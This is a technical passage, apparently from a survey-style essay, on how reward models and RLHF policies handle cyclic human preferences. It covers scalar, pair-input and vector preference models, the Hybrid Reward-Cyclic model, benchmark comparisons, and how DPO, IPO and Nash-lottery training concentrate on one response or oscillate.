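The second kind of model could learn to infer the order when training included distant pairs, or after pretraining on linear regression, which encouraged it to represent items along a line. Like the first kind, a reward model stores what it learns from comparisons in its weights. An AI judge that sees labeled examples in its prompt is closer to the second kind, so it and the reward model might make different predictions about unseen pairs even when given the same comparisons.

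The shape of the order also matters. *Boule or Baguette* (2026) tested transformers on orders that split into branches, training them on items up to a certain distance apart and testing them on items farther apart. As the number of branches grew, accuracy fell quickly for models that answered directly but stayed high for models that wrote out their reasoning first.

### Why additive networks cannot learn a cycle

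The opposite test, called transverse patterning, asks the learner to memorize A over B, B over C and C over A. Scalar networks can't do this, and neither can some networks that receive both items. Suppose the output is additive, meaning that it adds a number for the first item to a number for the second:

f(first, second) = u(first) + v(second)

A positive output means the first item wins. To learn the cycle, the network must make f(A, B), f(B, C) and f(C, A) all positive, and f(B, A), f(C, B) and f(A, C) all negative. But each set of three adds up to the same total, u(A) + u(B) + u(C) + v(A) + v(B) + v(C), which can't be both positive and negative. A network therefore needs both responses as input and features that depend on particular combinations of them.

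Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, work out how much such features contribute. For a broad family of models with fixed features, they split the output into a ranking and a term for each specific pair:

f(j, k) = r(j) − r(k) + t(j, k)

After training, the pair term t is zero for any pair the model has not seen. The conjunctivity factor, α, determines how easily the model can use pair terms. At α = 0 the model is additive and has only the ranking, and at α = 1 it has only the pair terms, which work like a lookup table. A network with one hidden layer of ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs) has an α of about 0.15.

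In the three-item cycle, the ranking is flat and the model relies entirely on pair terms. If the training target is 1 for the first item winning and −1 for it losing, the output is the target multiplied by

α / (α + 1/c)

where larger values of c mean weaker regularization of the weights. With α = 0.15 and c = 10, the output is 0.6 times the target, so the model gets all three preferences right. Any α above zero gives the right directions, although a small α combined with strong regularization makes the predictions weak.

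### A loop inside a longer list

Real preferences are more likely to mix an order with a few cycles than to be entirely cyclic. Cheng and Lippl test this case with a task they call transitive inference with exceptions. In one version, nine items are ranked from A to I, and the model is trained on every neighboring pair plus one exception, F over D, which puts D, E and F in a loop. They want the model to learn the loop and still predict that C beats G, since C ranks above the loop and G below it.

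The table shows the rankings that solve Cheng and Lippl's equations with almost no regularization.

| α | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| 0.15 | 1.15 | 0.55 | 0.15 | −0.19 | 0 | 0.19 | −0.15 | −0.55 | −1.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.09 | −0.02 | −0.17 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.02 | −0.09 | −0.36 |

The additive model in the first row has the same flat stretch as the squeezed scores in Kirchner's experiment, although Cheng and Lippl use squared error rather than the Bradley-Terry loss. The additive model gets only the loop wrong. The models in the other two rows learn every training pair, including those in the loop, but their rankings slope the wrong way between D and F.

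The reverse slope keeps the weights small. If the ranking is flat across the loop, the items before the loop must score far above zero and the items after it far below, which requires large ranking weights. Letting the ranking rise across the loop brings both ends closer to zero, and pair terms correct the resulting errors on D, E and F. With a higher α, those corrections need smaller weights and the ranking rises more. At α = 0.5 it rises enough to put G above C, so the model gets that unseen pair wrong even though it fits all its training data.

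For this list, the error appears when 3α + 2/c is greater than 1. With almost no regularization, it appears for any α above 1/3. With α = 0.15, it appears for any c below about 3.6. Regularization can therefore cause an error on unseen pairs while also making the model worse at memorizing the loop, even though it usually helps a model generalize.

The model can also make errors on pairs with only one item in the loop. An earlier paper, *A Mathematical Theory of Relational Generalization in the Face of Exceptions* (Cheng and Lippl, 2025), reports that with seven items and the exception E over C, α must be below 0.3 for the model to generalize. Solving the equations for that list gives a limit of about 0.28, above which the model starts to get B over E and C over F wrong.

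To test the theory on language models, Cheng and Lippl fine-tuned four models with between one and four billion parameters. The prompts asked whether one sports team would beat another, or which of two poker hands was more likely to win. Both competitors appeared in the prompt, so these were pair-input models. When the training comparisons contained no exception to the order, the models generally extended the order to new pairs. When there was an exception, they still did so within the sections before and after the loop. Their accuracy on the loop and on pairs from opposite sides of it varied widely, and some models were wrong more than half the time. As the theory predicts, making the ordered sections longer hurt accuracy more than making the loop longer.

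The fit was not perfect. In low-rank adaptation, which trains only small added matrices, changing the size of those matrices did not have the same effect as changing regularization. The labels were also consistent, unlike most human preference data. Even so, a pair-input model can learn a cycle perfectly and still make mistakes on other pairs because of it. A scalar model that gives the items in the cycle nearly equal scores can get those other pairs right, but it gets the cycle wrong.

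### Testing different shares of cyclic labels

Cheng and Lippl varied the lengths of the list and the loop, but each list had only one exception. For reward models, varying the share of prompts with cyclic preferences would be more useful. Researchers could generate three responses to each of many prompts, assign transitive preferences to most prompts and cyclic ones to the rest, and increase the cyclic share in steps. They would then measure errors separately on the cyclic prompts, the transitive training prompts, and new prompts.

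The experiment would need a control in which coin tosses replace the cyclic labels. If the cycles are balanced and every pair is equally common, scalar networks should perform the same in both conditions, apart from sampling noise, because their expected loss is identical. Cycles should do more damage than coin tosses only when some pairs are more common than others, so the experiment should vary how often each pair is sampled as well as the share of cyclic labels. A pair-input network could perform differently in the two conditions even under equal sampling, and testing it on new prompts would show whether memorizing the cycles makes its other predictions worse.

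## Models built to represent cycles

A scalar reward model can't learn a cycle because it predicts every preference from the difference between two scores. Two other designs can learn a cycle perfectly. Pair-input models read both responses together, while vector models read each response separately and give it several numbers instead of one. Pair-input models become slow when there are many responses to compare, and small vector models have trouble with a response that is better than everything in the cycle.

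### Reading both responses together

Developers build a pair-input model by putting the prompt and both responses into one text and training a language model to predict the winner. Some add a layer that classifies the pair. Munos and colleagues instead told the model that it was an expert at rating summaries and had it answer 1 or 2. The network can in principle represent any table of preferences because it never scores the responses separately.

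Comparing every pair among K responses takes K(K − 1)/2 runs of the network, which is 10 for five responses and 4,950 for 100. A scalar reward model needs only one run per response. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* that the extra runs are a serious handicap when developers want to pick the best of many generated responses.

The order of the two responses also affects the prediction. Language models encode each token's position and let each token draw only on the tokens before it, so they process the first response differently from the second. Developers usually shuffle the order in the training data, but Zhang and colleagues say that the output remains highly asymmetric. For example, a model might give A an 80 percent chance of winning when A comes first, and B a 40 percent chance when B comes first. These chances should add up to 100 percent,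 because exactly one response must win, but they add up to 120.

Developers can enforce consistency by running the model in both orders. If f(A, B) is the log odds that the first response wins, they can use

L(A, B) = [f(A, B) − f(B, A)] / 2

Swapping A and B changes only the sign of L, so the two probabilities must add up to one. In the example, f(A, B) is 1.39 and f(B, A) is −0.41, so L(A, B) is 0.90. This gives A a 71 percent chance of winning and B a 29 percent chance. Any constant bonus for coming first cancels out. But the correction doubles the number of runs, to 9,900 for 100 responses. It can also hide that a model is useless, because a model that always picks the first response will predict an even split, as if people were indifferent.

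The correction doesn't help the additive networks described in the previous section, which add a number for the first response, u, to a number for the second, v. Half the difference between the two orders is then

[u(A) − v(A)]/2 − [u(B) − v(B)]/2

This is a difference between two scores, so the corrected network is just a scalar reward model.

### Giving each response a vector

Zhang and colleagues avoid both the extra runs and the order effects with their General Preference Model. A language model reads each response separately, as in a scalar reward model, but outputs a list of numbers, or vector. In the simplest version, the vector has two coordinates, which can reuse the letters u and v, and the log odds are

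L(A, B) = u(A) × v(B) − v(A) × u(B)

Swapping A and B reverses the sign of the score whatever the network outputs, a property called skew-symmetry, so the probability that A is preferred and the probability that B is preferred always add up to one. Comparing 100 responses with each other takes only 100 runs of the network, because each response's vector is computed once and combining two vectors takes a few multiplications.

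If we draw the vectors as arrows from the origin, L(A, B) is the product of their lengths and the sine of the counterclockwise angle from A to B. A therefore beats B if B is less than half a turn counterclockwise from A. Arrows spaced around a full circle can each beat the next, with the last beating the first. Three arrows of length one, 120 degrees apart, represent rock-paper-scissors.

| Option | Angle | u | v |
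|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0° | 1 | 0 |
| Scissors | 120° | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Paper | 240° | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The log odds are the same for all three preferences:

- Rock over scissors: 1 × 0.87 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87
- Scissors over paper: (−0.5) × (−0.87) − 0.87 × (−0.5) = 0.87
- Paper over rock: (−0.5) × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

Each option therefore beats the next 70 percent of the time. Longer vectors give stronger preferences, and a length of about 1.27 would produce the 80 percent cycle from earlier sections. In the trained model, every vector has length one, and a separate part of the network, called a gate, sets the scale based on the prompt. The training loss divides the log odds by 0.1. Without scaling by the gate, this would turn log odds of 0.87 into 8.7, a preference of more than 99.9 percent.

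The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which every response has the same second coordinate. If v is always 1, the formula becomes u(A) − u(B), the difference between two scores. The arrows then all end on one horizontal line above the origin, so they are less than half a turn apart and can't form a cycle.

If v is always positive but varies between responses, there are still no cycles, but the model can represent more than Bradley-Terry. The formula can be rewritten as

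L(A, B) = v(A) × v(B) × [u(A)/v(A) − u(B)/v(B)]

Each response now has a rating, u/v, and a weight, v, that scales how decisive all its comparisons are. This model resembles Xing's account of attention if the product of two responses' weights is treated as the attention paid to that pair. The model can exactly fit the invented table from the first section, in which people prefer A to B and A to C with probability 0.6, and B to C with probability 0.9.

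| | Rating (u/v) | Weight (v) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.20 | 0.185 |
| B | 1.10 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 1 |

These ratings put A first, as the majority preferences do, but a Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison puts B first. A vector model can therefore improve on Bradley-Terry even when the preferences contain no cycles.

Two coordinates can fit any table of log odds for three options. Larger tables may need more, but n coordinates are always enough for n options. The model groups its coordinates into pairs, applies the two-coordinate formula to each pair and adds the results. Zhang and colleagues trained models with two to eight coordinates, so these models can represent only some of the possible patterns among 100 responses. The gate also sets the weight of each pair for a given prompt. The researchers suggest that different pairs may capture qualities such as helpfulness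 or style, but the training labels record only which response won, so nothing forces the pairs to match such qualities.

### Origins in game ratings

The formula comes from work on rating players. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (Lee and Chen, 2026) describes the blade-chest model, which Chen and Joachims introduced in 2016 and which calculates log odds in the same way. The two-coordinate version is also known as a disc game. Bertrand and colleagues prove that, apart from borderline cases, the players in a disc game either have a consistent order or can all be arranged in a single loop. Each player is a point in the plane, and there is a loop if the origin lies inside the smallest convex shape that contains all the points. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle around the origin, while the points of a Bradley-Terry model all lie on one side of it.

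Balduzzi and colleagues introduced multidimensional Elo in 2018. It gives each player an ordinary rating based on their log odds against everyone else, then uses pairs of coordinates to represent the cyclic part of the log odds, which the ratings leave out. Bertrand and colleagues skip the separate rating and break the whole table of log odds into components called disc games. They prove that at most one of these components can be transitive, and they use the largest to judge whether the original game is mainly transitive or mainly cyclic.

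These rating systems estimate separate coordinates for each player, so they can't make predictions about a player with no recorded games. The General Preference Model computes coordinates from text, which lets it compare responses that nobody has labeled.

### Tests on constructed cycles

Zhang and colleagues tested their model on cycles built from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates responses separately for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for sets of three responses in which A beats B on one criterion, B beats C on another, and C beats A on whichever criterion completes the loop. They recorded each comparison as a preference without naming the criterion. This produced four datasets, each with 216 to 363 examples and each leaving out one of the four criteria. They trained both kinds of model on top of Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model.

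| Dataset | Bradley-Terry accuracy | General Preference Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.4% | 100% |
| 2 | 61.6% | 100% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 100% |
| 4 | 62.9% | 100% |

The Bradley-Terry model behaved like a random guess on only the third dataset, although the paper's abstract makes that claim about any Bradley-Terry model on cyclic preferences. Since a ranking can match at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, a scalar model can get at most 67 percent right if the test includes every pair equally. Three of the four results are close to that limit. The scores may have been nearly equal, as theory predicts for a balanced cycle, but accuracy depends only on which score is higher.

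The perfect accuracy shows that the vector model can learn to represent cycles. It is weaker evidence that the model would recognize a cycle on a new prompt, because the test used different comparison pairs but drew them from the same datasets as training. The cycles are also artificial, since they come from switching criteria between comparisons. If the model were given the criterion for each pair, it could predict all these preferences with one ordinary score per criterion.

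### A response that beats the whole cycle

Suppose three responses contain the same factual error and differ only in style, and people's preferences among them form a cycle. A fourth response, D, is correct, and most people prefer it to each of the others. A scalar model can predict that D is preferred to all three, but a two-coordinate vector model that represents the cycle cannot.

In the rock-paper-scissors example, the coordinates of the three arrows add up to zero. For any fourth arrow D, the log odds against the three must therefore add up to zero as well:

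L(D, rock) + L(D, scissors) + L(D, paper) = 0

D's log odds against rock, paper and scissors can't all be positive. If D has length one and points straight up, for example, its log odds are 0.5 against scissors, 0.5 against paper and −1 against rock. Changing D's length makes all three preferences stronger or weaker but doesn't change who wins. No item can beat every member of a two-coordinate cycle, because the origin always lies inside the shape formed by the members, so some weighted sum of their coordinates, with all the weights positive, is zero.

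A second pair of coordinates solves the problem. Rock, scissors and paper keep their places in the first pair and all get (0, 1) in the second. D gets (0, 0) in the first and (1, 1) in the second. The second pair does not change the comparisons within the cycle, but it gives D log odds of 1, or a 73 percent chance of winning, against each member. It acts as a Bradley-Terry score of 1 for D and 0 for the others.

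Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove the general version of this result in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*. A vector model can represent a cycle together with a response that beats all of its members if and only if it has at least two pairs of coordinates. They also claim that no fixed number of coordinates is enough for every cycle. Their proof shows only that no response can beat the whole cycle when every pair of coordinates repeats the same circle, which doesn't rule out other arrangements.

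The second claim is true if representing a cycle means matching the log odds exactly, but not if the model only has to get the direction of each step around the loop right. In that case, four coordinates are enough for a cycle of any length, by the construction that Huang and colleagues use to prove their first claim. Exact matching is more demanding. For example, five responses might be arranged in a circle, each beating the next two and losing to the other two, all by the same margin. Matching these log odds exactly takes all four coordinates, and the five vectors must add up to zero. A sixth response's log odds against them then also add up to zero, so it can't beat all five. Larger balanced cycles cause the same problem for models with more coordinates.

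### Adding a score

Huang and colleagues propose a Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, which adds an ordinary score to the vector formula:

L(A, B) = [r(A) − r(B)] + c(A, B)

Here r is a scalar reward and c is the skew-symmetric product of the two vectors. The vectors have length one, so c has a maximum size for any given prompt. A response whose reward is far enough above the others will therefore beat every member of a cycle, however complicated the cycle is. Huang and colleagues also clip the rewards to a fixed range to keep training stable, so this works only if the range is wide enough for a difference in rewards to outweigh c.

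A slightly larger vector model could represent everything the hybrid can. As Huang and colleagues acknowledge, the hybrid's score is equivalent to an extra pair of coordinates with one of them fixed, as in the Bradley-Terry special case. Including the score may still help because the network doesn't have to learn this arrangement during training.

To test this, they built another dataset from UltraFeedback. Each prompt had three responses in a cycle and a fourth that beat all three, giving six pairs. Accuracy first rose from about 50 to 75 percent as the models learned to prefer the dominant response, then to 100 percent as they learned the cycle. A model that gets the dominant response's three pairs right and guesses on the other three would average 4.5 correct out of six, or 75 percent. The hybrid reached 75 percent sooner than a four-coordinate General Preference Model and ended with higher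 accuracy. A two-coordinate General Preference Model failed to learn the cycle, as the theorem would suggest.

Huang and colleagues did not include a Bradley-Terry model in this comparison. Such a model could have reached 83 percent accuracy by ranking the dominant response first and getting two of the three cyclic preferences right. Accuracy must therefore exceed 83 percent, not just 75 percent, to show by itself that a model has learned a cycle.

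### A score hidden in the cyclic term

The hybrid is meant to separate the transitive part of people's preferences from the cyclic part, as the Hodge decomposition does. For c to be purely cyclic, each response's values of c against all the others must average to zero. Huang and colleagues show that this happens if the vectors average to zero. But when they checked a hybrid with two cyclic coordinates trained on Gemma-2B, the average vector was about (0.13, −0.51), which has a length of 0.53. The length would be zero if the vectors cancelled out and one if they all pointed the same way.

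We can calculate what this does to the cyclic term. If m is the average vector,

c(A, B) = [c(A, m) − c(B, m)] + c(A − m, B − m)

The first part is a difference between two scores, and only the second part is purely cyclic, so the term meant to represent cycles also contains a hidden score. Huang and colleagues agree that the term may capture some transitive signal, and argue that the hybrid still predicts preferences better than the General Preference Model. That is a fair defense of the hybrid's predictions, but the size of c is still not a reliable measure of how cyclic people's preferences are, because a large value could come entirely from the hidden score.

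Training doesn't correct this because the loss depends only on the total log odds, which don't change when part of the score moves from r to c. Developers could separate the two parts afterward by subtracting the average vector and adding the hidden score to r. They should average over responses to the same prompt, since those are the ones being compared. The published average covers a whole dataset, so it doesn't show how large the hidden score is for any particular prompt. Multidimensional Elo avoids the problem by calculating the ratings first and fitting the cyclic coordinates only to the remainder.

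### Gains on ordinary benchmarks

Huang and colleagues also trained all three kinds of model on about 80,000 ordinary preference pairs, using Gemma-2B and the larger Llama-3.1-8B as base models, and tested them on RewardBench 2. The table gives the average accuracy over the benchmark's six subject areas, using the better of two sizes for the General Preference Model and the hybrid.

| | Gemma-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
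|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 55.93 | 70.10 |
| General Preference Model | 56.40 | 70.08 |
| Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model | 57.63 | 70.95 |

The hybrid scores highest with both base models, but it leads Bradley-Terry by only 1.70 points with Gemma and 0.85 with Llama. The paper gives no error bars. The published percentages are consistent with subject areas of between 102 and 495 questions, which would give each average a standard error of about 1.2 or 1.3 points. Comparing models on the same questions is more precise, but differences between training runs add uncertainty. Reporting the better of two sizes also favors the newer models, since there was only one Bradley-Terry model for each base model.

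Changing details of the hybrid had effects of similar size. Replacing the gate with a single learned number lowered one Gemma version's average by 1.14 points. Letting the vectors have any length raised one Llama version's average from 70.67 to 71.25, above the best result for the full hybrid.

Huang and colleagues emphasize the Ties questions, which have several equally valid answers. With Llama, the hybrid scored 74.51 percent on these questions and Bradley-Terry scored 73.53 percent. All the published Ties scores are multiples of 1/102, so this difference is probably one question.

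Results on the original RewardBench also vary between papers. With Gemma-2B, Zhang and colleagues reported 74.85 percent for Bradley-Terry and 82.29 percent for their best General Preference Model, a gain of 7.44 points. Huang and colleagues trained their own versions and reported 79.76 percent for Bradley-Terry and 80.99 percent for the best General Preference Model, a gain of 1.23 points. Their Bradley-Terry score was almost five points higher than Zhang and colleagues', so most of the original gain may have come from a weak baseline.

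Even a reliable gain would be weak evidence about cycles. Outside the Ties questions, each RewardBench 2 question has only one good response, so a scalar model could answer them all correctly by scoring that response highest. The hybrid might do better because it has more parameters, or because it can fit transitive preferences that Bradley-Terry can't, like those in the invented table. Its cyclic term might also absorb contradictions in the training data that would otherwise distort the scores, and we couldn't tell from the benchmark which explanation was right.

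The training data may not have contained any cycles among individual responses either, because each response typically appears in only one comparison. In that case, anything the cyclic term learns must come from similarities between responses to different prompts.

### Mistaking noise for cycles

A model that can represent cycles can also learn false ones from random errors in the labels. Suppose people are indifferent among three responses and each pair has ten labels. In about a third of such datasets, chance alone would produce a cyclic component at least as large as that of a real cycle in which each response is preferred to the next with a probability of about 60 percent. A two-coordinate vector model could fit this component exactly. A Bradley-Terry model cannot fit it because it gives each response a single score, which also prevents it from learning real cycles.

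This protection is valuable if real cycles are weak. After correcting for noise, Xing's estimate for chatbot votes was equivalent to cycles in which each option is preferred to the next only about 52 percent of the time. With ten labels per pair, chance variation would usually be much larger than that two-point difference from an even split.

Lee and Chen address the problem by limiting the complexity of the fitted preferences. They choose the table of log odds that best fits the data, subject to a cap on its nuclear norm, which is the sum of the table's singular values. Each singular value measures the strength of a separate pattern in the table. The cap favors tables with a few strong patterns over tables with many, much as using few coordinates does. Unlike the blade-chest model, their method has no local optima worse than the best fit, so an algorithm can reliably find the best fit.

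They prove that, with high probability, the average squared error in the estimated preference probabilities is at most

constant × C × 1/√(n × p)

Here n is the number of options, p is roughly the share of pairs that people compare, and C grows with the complexity the cap allows. The paper also proves that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case. The product n × p is roughly the number of opponents each option faces, so halving the bound takes four times as many opponents.

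The theorem requires the number of opponents to grow at least as fast as the logarithm of n. This is realistic for sports or chatbot leaderboards, where competitors meet many opponents. Lee and Chen applied their method to professional matches in the video game StarCraft II, where players choose between strategies that counter each other. In their best predictive model, more than 70 percent of triples violated stochastic transitivity, although their definition counts some violations that aren't majority cycles. They report that the method outperforms Bradley-Terry when preferences are intransitive and still performs well when they are mostly transitive, as in professional tennis.

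The guarantee doesn't cover a typical reward-model dataset, in which each response is compared with only one other, and there is no similar guarantee that the cycles a neural network learns from such data are real. Checking would require several new labels for every pair among the same responses. If the vector model has learned real cycles, it should predict the new labels better than a scalar model fitted to the same original labels, and its advantage should be largest on the responses where it predicts a cycle.

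## What happens when a policy is trained on cyclic preferences

Training a policy magnifies any score gaps the reward model has learned from a cycle. If the scores are equal, the policy keeps its original mixture of responses. If they differ even moderately, it may give one response almost every time, even though most people would prefer another. When developers collect new comparisons from the trained policy, the favored response can also change from round to round. Methods based on game theory are designed to reach a stable mixture instead, but their benchmark gains so far are weak evidence that they handle cycles well.

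### From small gaps to near-certain choices

The goal of RLHF, given in the first section, is a high average score minus a KL penalty with weight β. The policy that achieves this goal best is

policy(y) ∝ reference(y) × exp( r(y) / β )

where ∝ means that we rescale the results to add up to one. Real training usually stops short of this optimum, but it pushes the policy in this direction.

If three responses have equal scores, the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same number and leaves their proportions unchanged. This can preserve a poor mix of responses. In the usual cycle, 80 percent of people prefer A to B, 80 percent prefer B to C, and 80 percent prefer C to A. If the reference model gives A 70 percent of the time, B 20 percent and C 10 percent, the trained policy will do the same, and people will prefer C to its responses 65 percent of the time.

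Unequal scores have a much larger effect. When people compared C with A too rarely, the reward model learned scores of ln 2 for A, 0 for B and −ln 2 for C. With β = 0.1, each gap of ln 2 multiplies the odds of giving the higher-scoring response rather than the lower one by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A policy that started out giving all three responses equally often would end up giving A 99.9 percent of the time. Since 80 percent of people prefer C to A, the policy's worst-case win rate (its win rate against its strongest opponent) would be about 0.2. With the same scores and β = 1, the policy would give A 57 percent of the time and have a worst-case win rate of 0.41.

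Developers may have good reasons to choose a small penalty weight β. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) tried values of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 for three training methods, and 0.001 produced the responses that scored highest under their preference model. At that value, a score gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response over the lower-scoring one by about 22,000.

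Weak cycles do less damage. If only 52 percent of people hold each preference and the sampling is just as uneven, a policy with β = 0.1 gives A about 48 percent of the time, B 31 percent and C 20 percent. A smaller β would still concentrate the policy on A, but only 52 percent of people would prefer C to A.

### Training directly on comparisons

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model, but it doesn't avoid this problem. Rearranging the formula above gives every policy an implied score for each response:

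β × ln( policy(y) / reference(y) )

DPO puts these implied scores into the Bradley-Terry loss and adjusts the policy to lower that loss. If the policy can set each response's probability freely, the implied scores end up equal to those a reward model would learn from the same data. The uneven cycle therefore gives A the same factor of 1,024 over B.

Identity preference optimization (IPO), which Azar and colleagues introduced, replaces the score with a win rate. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, give its exact solution, which in the notation used here is

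policy(y) ∝ reference(y) × exp( W(y) / β )

Here W(y) is the average probability that people prefer y to a response drawn from a fixed distribution, usually the one that supplied the training data. Because W(y) lies between 0 and 1, IPO cannot multiply the odds between two responses by more than e^(1/β), or about 22,000 when β = 0.1. Unanimous labels can push Bradley-Terry scores apart without limit.

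IPO still depends on the sampling. Drawing responses at random gives the same 45, 45 and 10 percent split between pairs if B makes up 9/13 of the draws and A and C make up 2/13 each. The win rates are then 0.66 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.34 for C. With β = 0.1 and a uniform starting policy, IPO produces A 81 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent for DPO. Most of that difference comes from scale, since the win-rate gap between A and B is 0.16 and the score gap is 0.69. To match DPO's factor of 1,024 in favor of A over B, IPO would need a β of about 0.023.

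Chen and colleagues prove that no single sampling distribution makes IPO rank the Condorcet winner first for every set of preferences that has one. But for any particular set that has one, some distribution does. In the invented table from the first section, A beats B and C with probability 0.6, and B beats C with probability 0.9. IPO ranks A first if C makes up less than a quarter of the sampled responses, and B first if C makes up more than a quarter. When preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, IPO gets the order right whatever the sampling distribution.

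### When the policy supplies the next comparisons

Developers often repeat the whole process. The trained policy writes new responses, people compare them, and the results train the next policy. If the preferences are cyclic, successive policies can move away from a behavior and later return to it.

Suppose the current policy almost always gives A, so nearly all the new comparisons are between A and one of the others. People prefer C to A and A to B, so a reward model trained only on these comparisons puts C above A by ln 4 and A above B by ln 4. With β = 0.1 and the original reference model, the next policy favors C over A by a factor of about a million. Most comparisons in the following round therefore involve C. B usually beats C and C usually beats A, so the reward model now ranks B highest. Comparisons with B then lead it to rank A highest again. Each new policy beats the previous one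 80 percent of the time, so developers who compare only successive versions would see what looks like steady improvement.

This result is derived, not observed in real training, and it requires the policy to produce the other responses occasionally. The policy in the earlier example gives C about once in a million responses. If people compared 100,000 random pairs of its responses, they would probably never see C, and the policy would stay on A. Developers could get either result depending on how they explore. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, find a related problem in methods that work with preferences directly. When the KL penalty is weak, these methods may explore too little through their own updates, and the resulting inefficiency can grow exponentially in 1/β. They propose a method that searches for responses more actively,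 and report consistent gains with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model.

Chen and colleagues work out when repeated IPO will fail to settle. In their model, a share λ of the sampled responses comes from the current policy and the rest from a fixed source. A second number, α, sets how closely the reference model follows the current policy, from 0 for a fixed reference to 1 for one that developers replace every round. For a balanced cycle of three responses, in which each beats the next with probability 1/2 + a, the policy keeps oscillating if

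α² + a²λ² / (3β²) > 1

With a fixed reference model, this means that the policy oscillates if β is below the values in this table.

| Probability of each preference in the cycle | All responses from the current policy | Half from the current policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.173 | 0.087 |
| 0.60 | 0.058 | 0.029 |
| 0.52 | 0.012 | 0.006 |

For the 80 percent cycle, β = 0.1 is well inside the unstable range. If we start from a policy that always gives A, IPO's formula gives C a probability of 95 percent after one round, B 93 percent after two and A 91 percent after three. With the same β, a policy trained on the 52 percent cycle would settle. But if developers replace the reference model every round, α is 1 and the policy oscillates however weak the cycle is, because nothing pulls it back to where it started.

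Chen and colleagues also ran these updates on preferences built from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response separately on several qualities. For every pair among four responses, they picked a quality at random and turned the difference in ratings into a preference probability. This gave 118 cyclic preference tables. Over 3,000 rounds, oscillations were larger on average when the updates were more aggressive or the reference followed the policy more closely. The tables varied a lot, and settings that produced oscillations for some cycles did not for others.

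These experiments support the mathematics, but they apply the formula for the best policy to small tables rather than training a language model. The cycles also come from switching criteria between pairs, as in the UltraFeedback tests in the previous section. A language model uses the same weights for thousands of prompts, so its policy may change more slowly, or in ways the formula doesn't predict.

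When preferences are strongly transitive, the settings that cause oscillation instead concentrate the policy on the best response. Developers therefore can't tell from a loss of variety alone whether the policy has found the best response or is partway through a cycle.

Munos and colleagues argue that a pair-input preference model makes repeated training easier. In the ideal case, its prediction for A and C depends only on how people compare A and C, so developers can keep the model and add new data instead of refitting every score. With limited data, the model will still be less accurate on pairs that people seldom compare.

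### The Nash lottery

Even a perfect preference model doesn't tell developers which response to train toward, because every response in a cycle loses to another. Munos and colleagues treat the choice as a game. Two policies each give a response to the same prompt, and each tries to maximize the chance that people prefer its response. The goal is the policy with the highest worst-case win rate:

maximize over policies: the minimum, over all opponents, of P(policy's response over opponent's response)

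The solution is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing only its own policy. The game treats both players identically, so the solution wins at least half the time against any opponent. This solution, called a Nash lottery, always exists, but it may have to be a mixture.

In the 80 percent cycle, the lottery gives each response a third of the time. Against an opponent that always gives C, it wins with probability 0.2 when it draws A, 0.8 when it draws B and 0.5 when it draws C, for an average of 0.5.

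When a cycle of three is uneven, each response gets a share proportional to the winning margin between the other two. Take the cycle from the second section, with log odds of 2 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 0.6 for C over A. The margins are 0.76, 0.46 and 0.29, so the lottery gives A 30 percent of the time, B 19 percent and C 50 percent. C gets the largest share even though its average win rate against the other two is 0.46. It is the only response that beats A, and the lottery gives it often enough that an opponent gains no advantage by always giving A. A scalar model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison would rank A first.

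Munos and colleagues also argue that the lottery responds more smoothly to changes in the population. In the example from their third section, three equal groups, each with one firm preference, produce a cycle. If the group that prefers A to B becomes slightly larger than the other two, A gets the highest score, and a policy trained on scores without a penalty will always give A. If that group becomes slightly smaller, the policy will always give B. The lottery barely changes in either case, because C's share equals the size of that group, and A and B split the rest.

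But a Nash lottery doesn't generally preserve minority preferences. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, it mixes responses if and only if there is no Condorcet winner. If one response beats every other by 51 to 49, the lottery gives that response every time. They also show that a Condorcet winner becomes unlikely as the number of responses grows. With three labelers, the chance of one falls roughly as 1/√n for n responses. This result comes from the same model of small panels as their theorem about cycles, so it is weaker evidence about large populations.

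### Adding the penalty back

Munos and colleagues add a KL penalty for both players, which gives the game exactly one equilibrium. At that equilibrium, the policy satisfies IPO's formula with itself as the opponent, so W(y) is the probability that people prefer y to a response sampled from the policy. This is the policy that repeated IPO updates leave unchanged when the reference is fixed and every sample comes from the current policy.

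With the penalty, the equilibrium policy can win less than half the time against some responses. Suppose again that the reference model gives A 70 percent of the time, B 20 percent and C 10 percent. With β = 0.1, the regularized equilibrium for the 80 percent cycle gives them about 50, 16 and 34 percent of the time. People would still prefer C to this policy's responses 60 percent of the time, down from 65 percent for the reference model. To get close to equal thirds, developers would need a smaller β, which makes the equilibrium harder to reach.

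### Why the average can settle while the policy circles

An algorithm can find a Nash lottery without ever producing a policy that plays it. Fictitious play, one of the oldest methods, plays the best reply to the average of all earlier rounds. In the 80 percent cycle, if it starts with A and keeps its current response when tied, it plays A once, C three times, B six times and then A nine times, with each run longer than the last. The policy at any moment is a single response, but each response's share of the whole history slowly approaches one third.

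Developers could use that average by choosing one of the past policies at random for each response, but with language models this means storing many large networks. Developers would rather have a single final policy that is itself close to the equilibrium.

Nash-MD, the algorithm that Munos and colleagues propose, gets there by changing the opponent. At each step, the policy improves against a mixture of itself and the reference model, and the pull toward the reference damps the circling. They prove that after T steps with a suitable step size, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the current policy is at most

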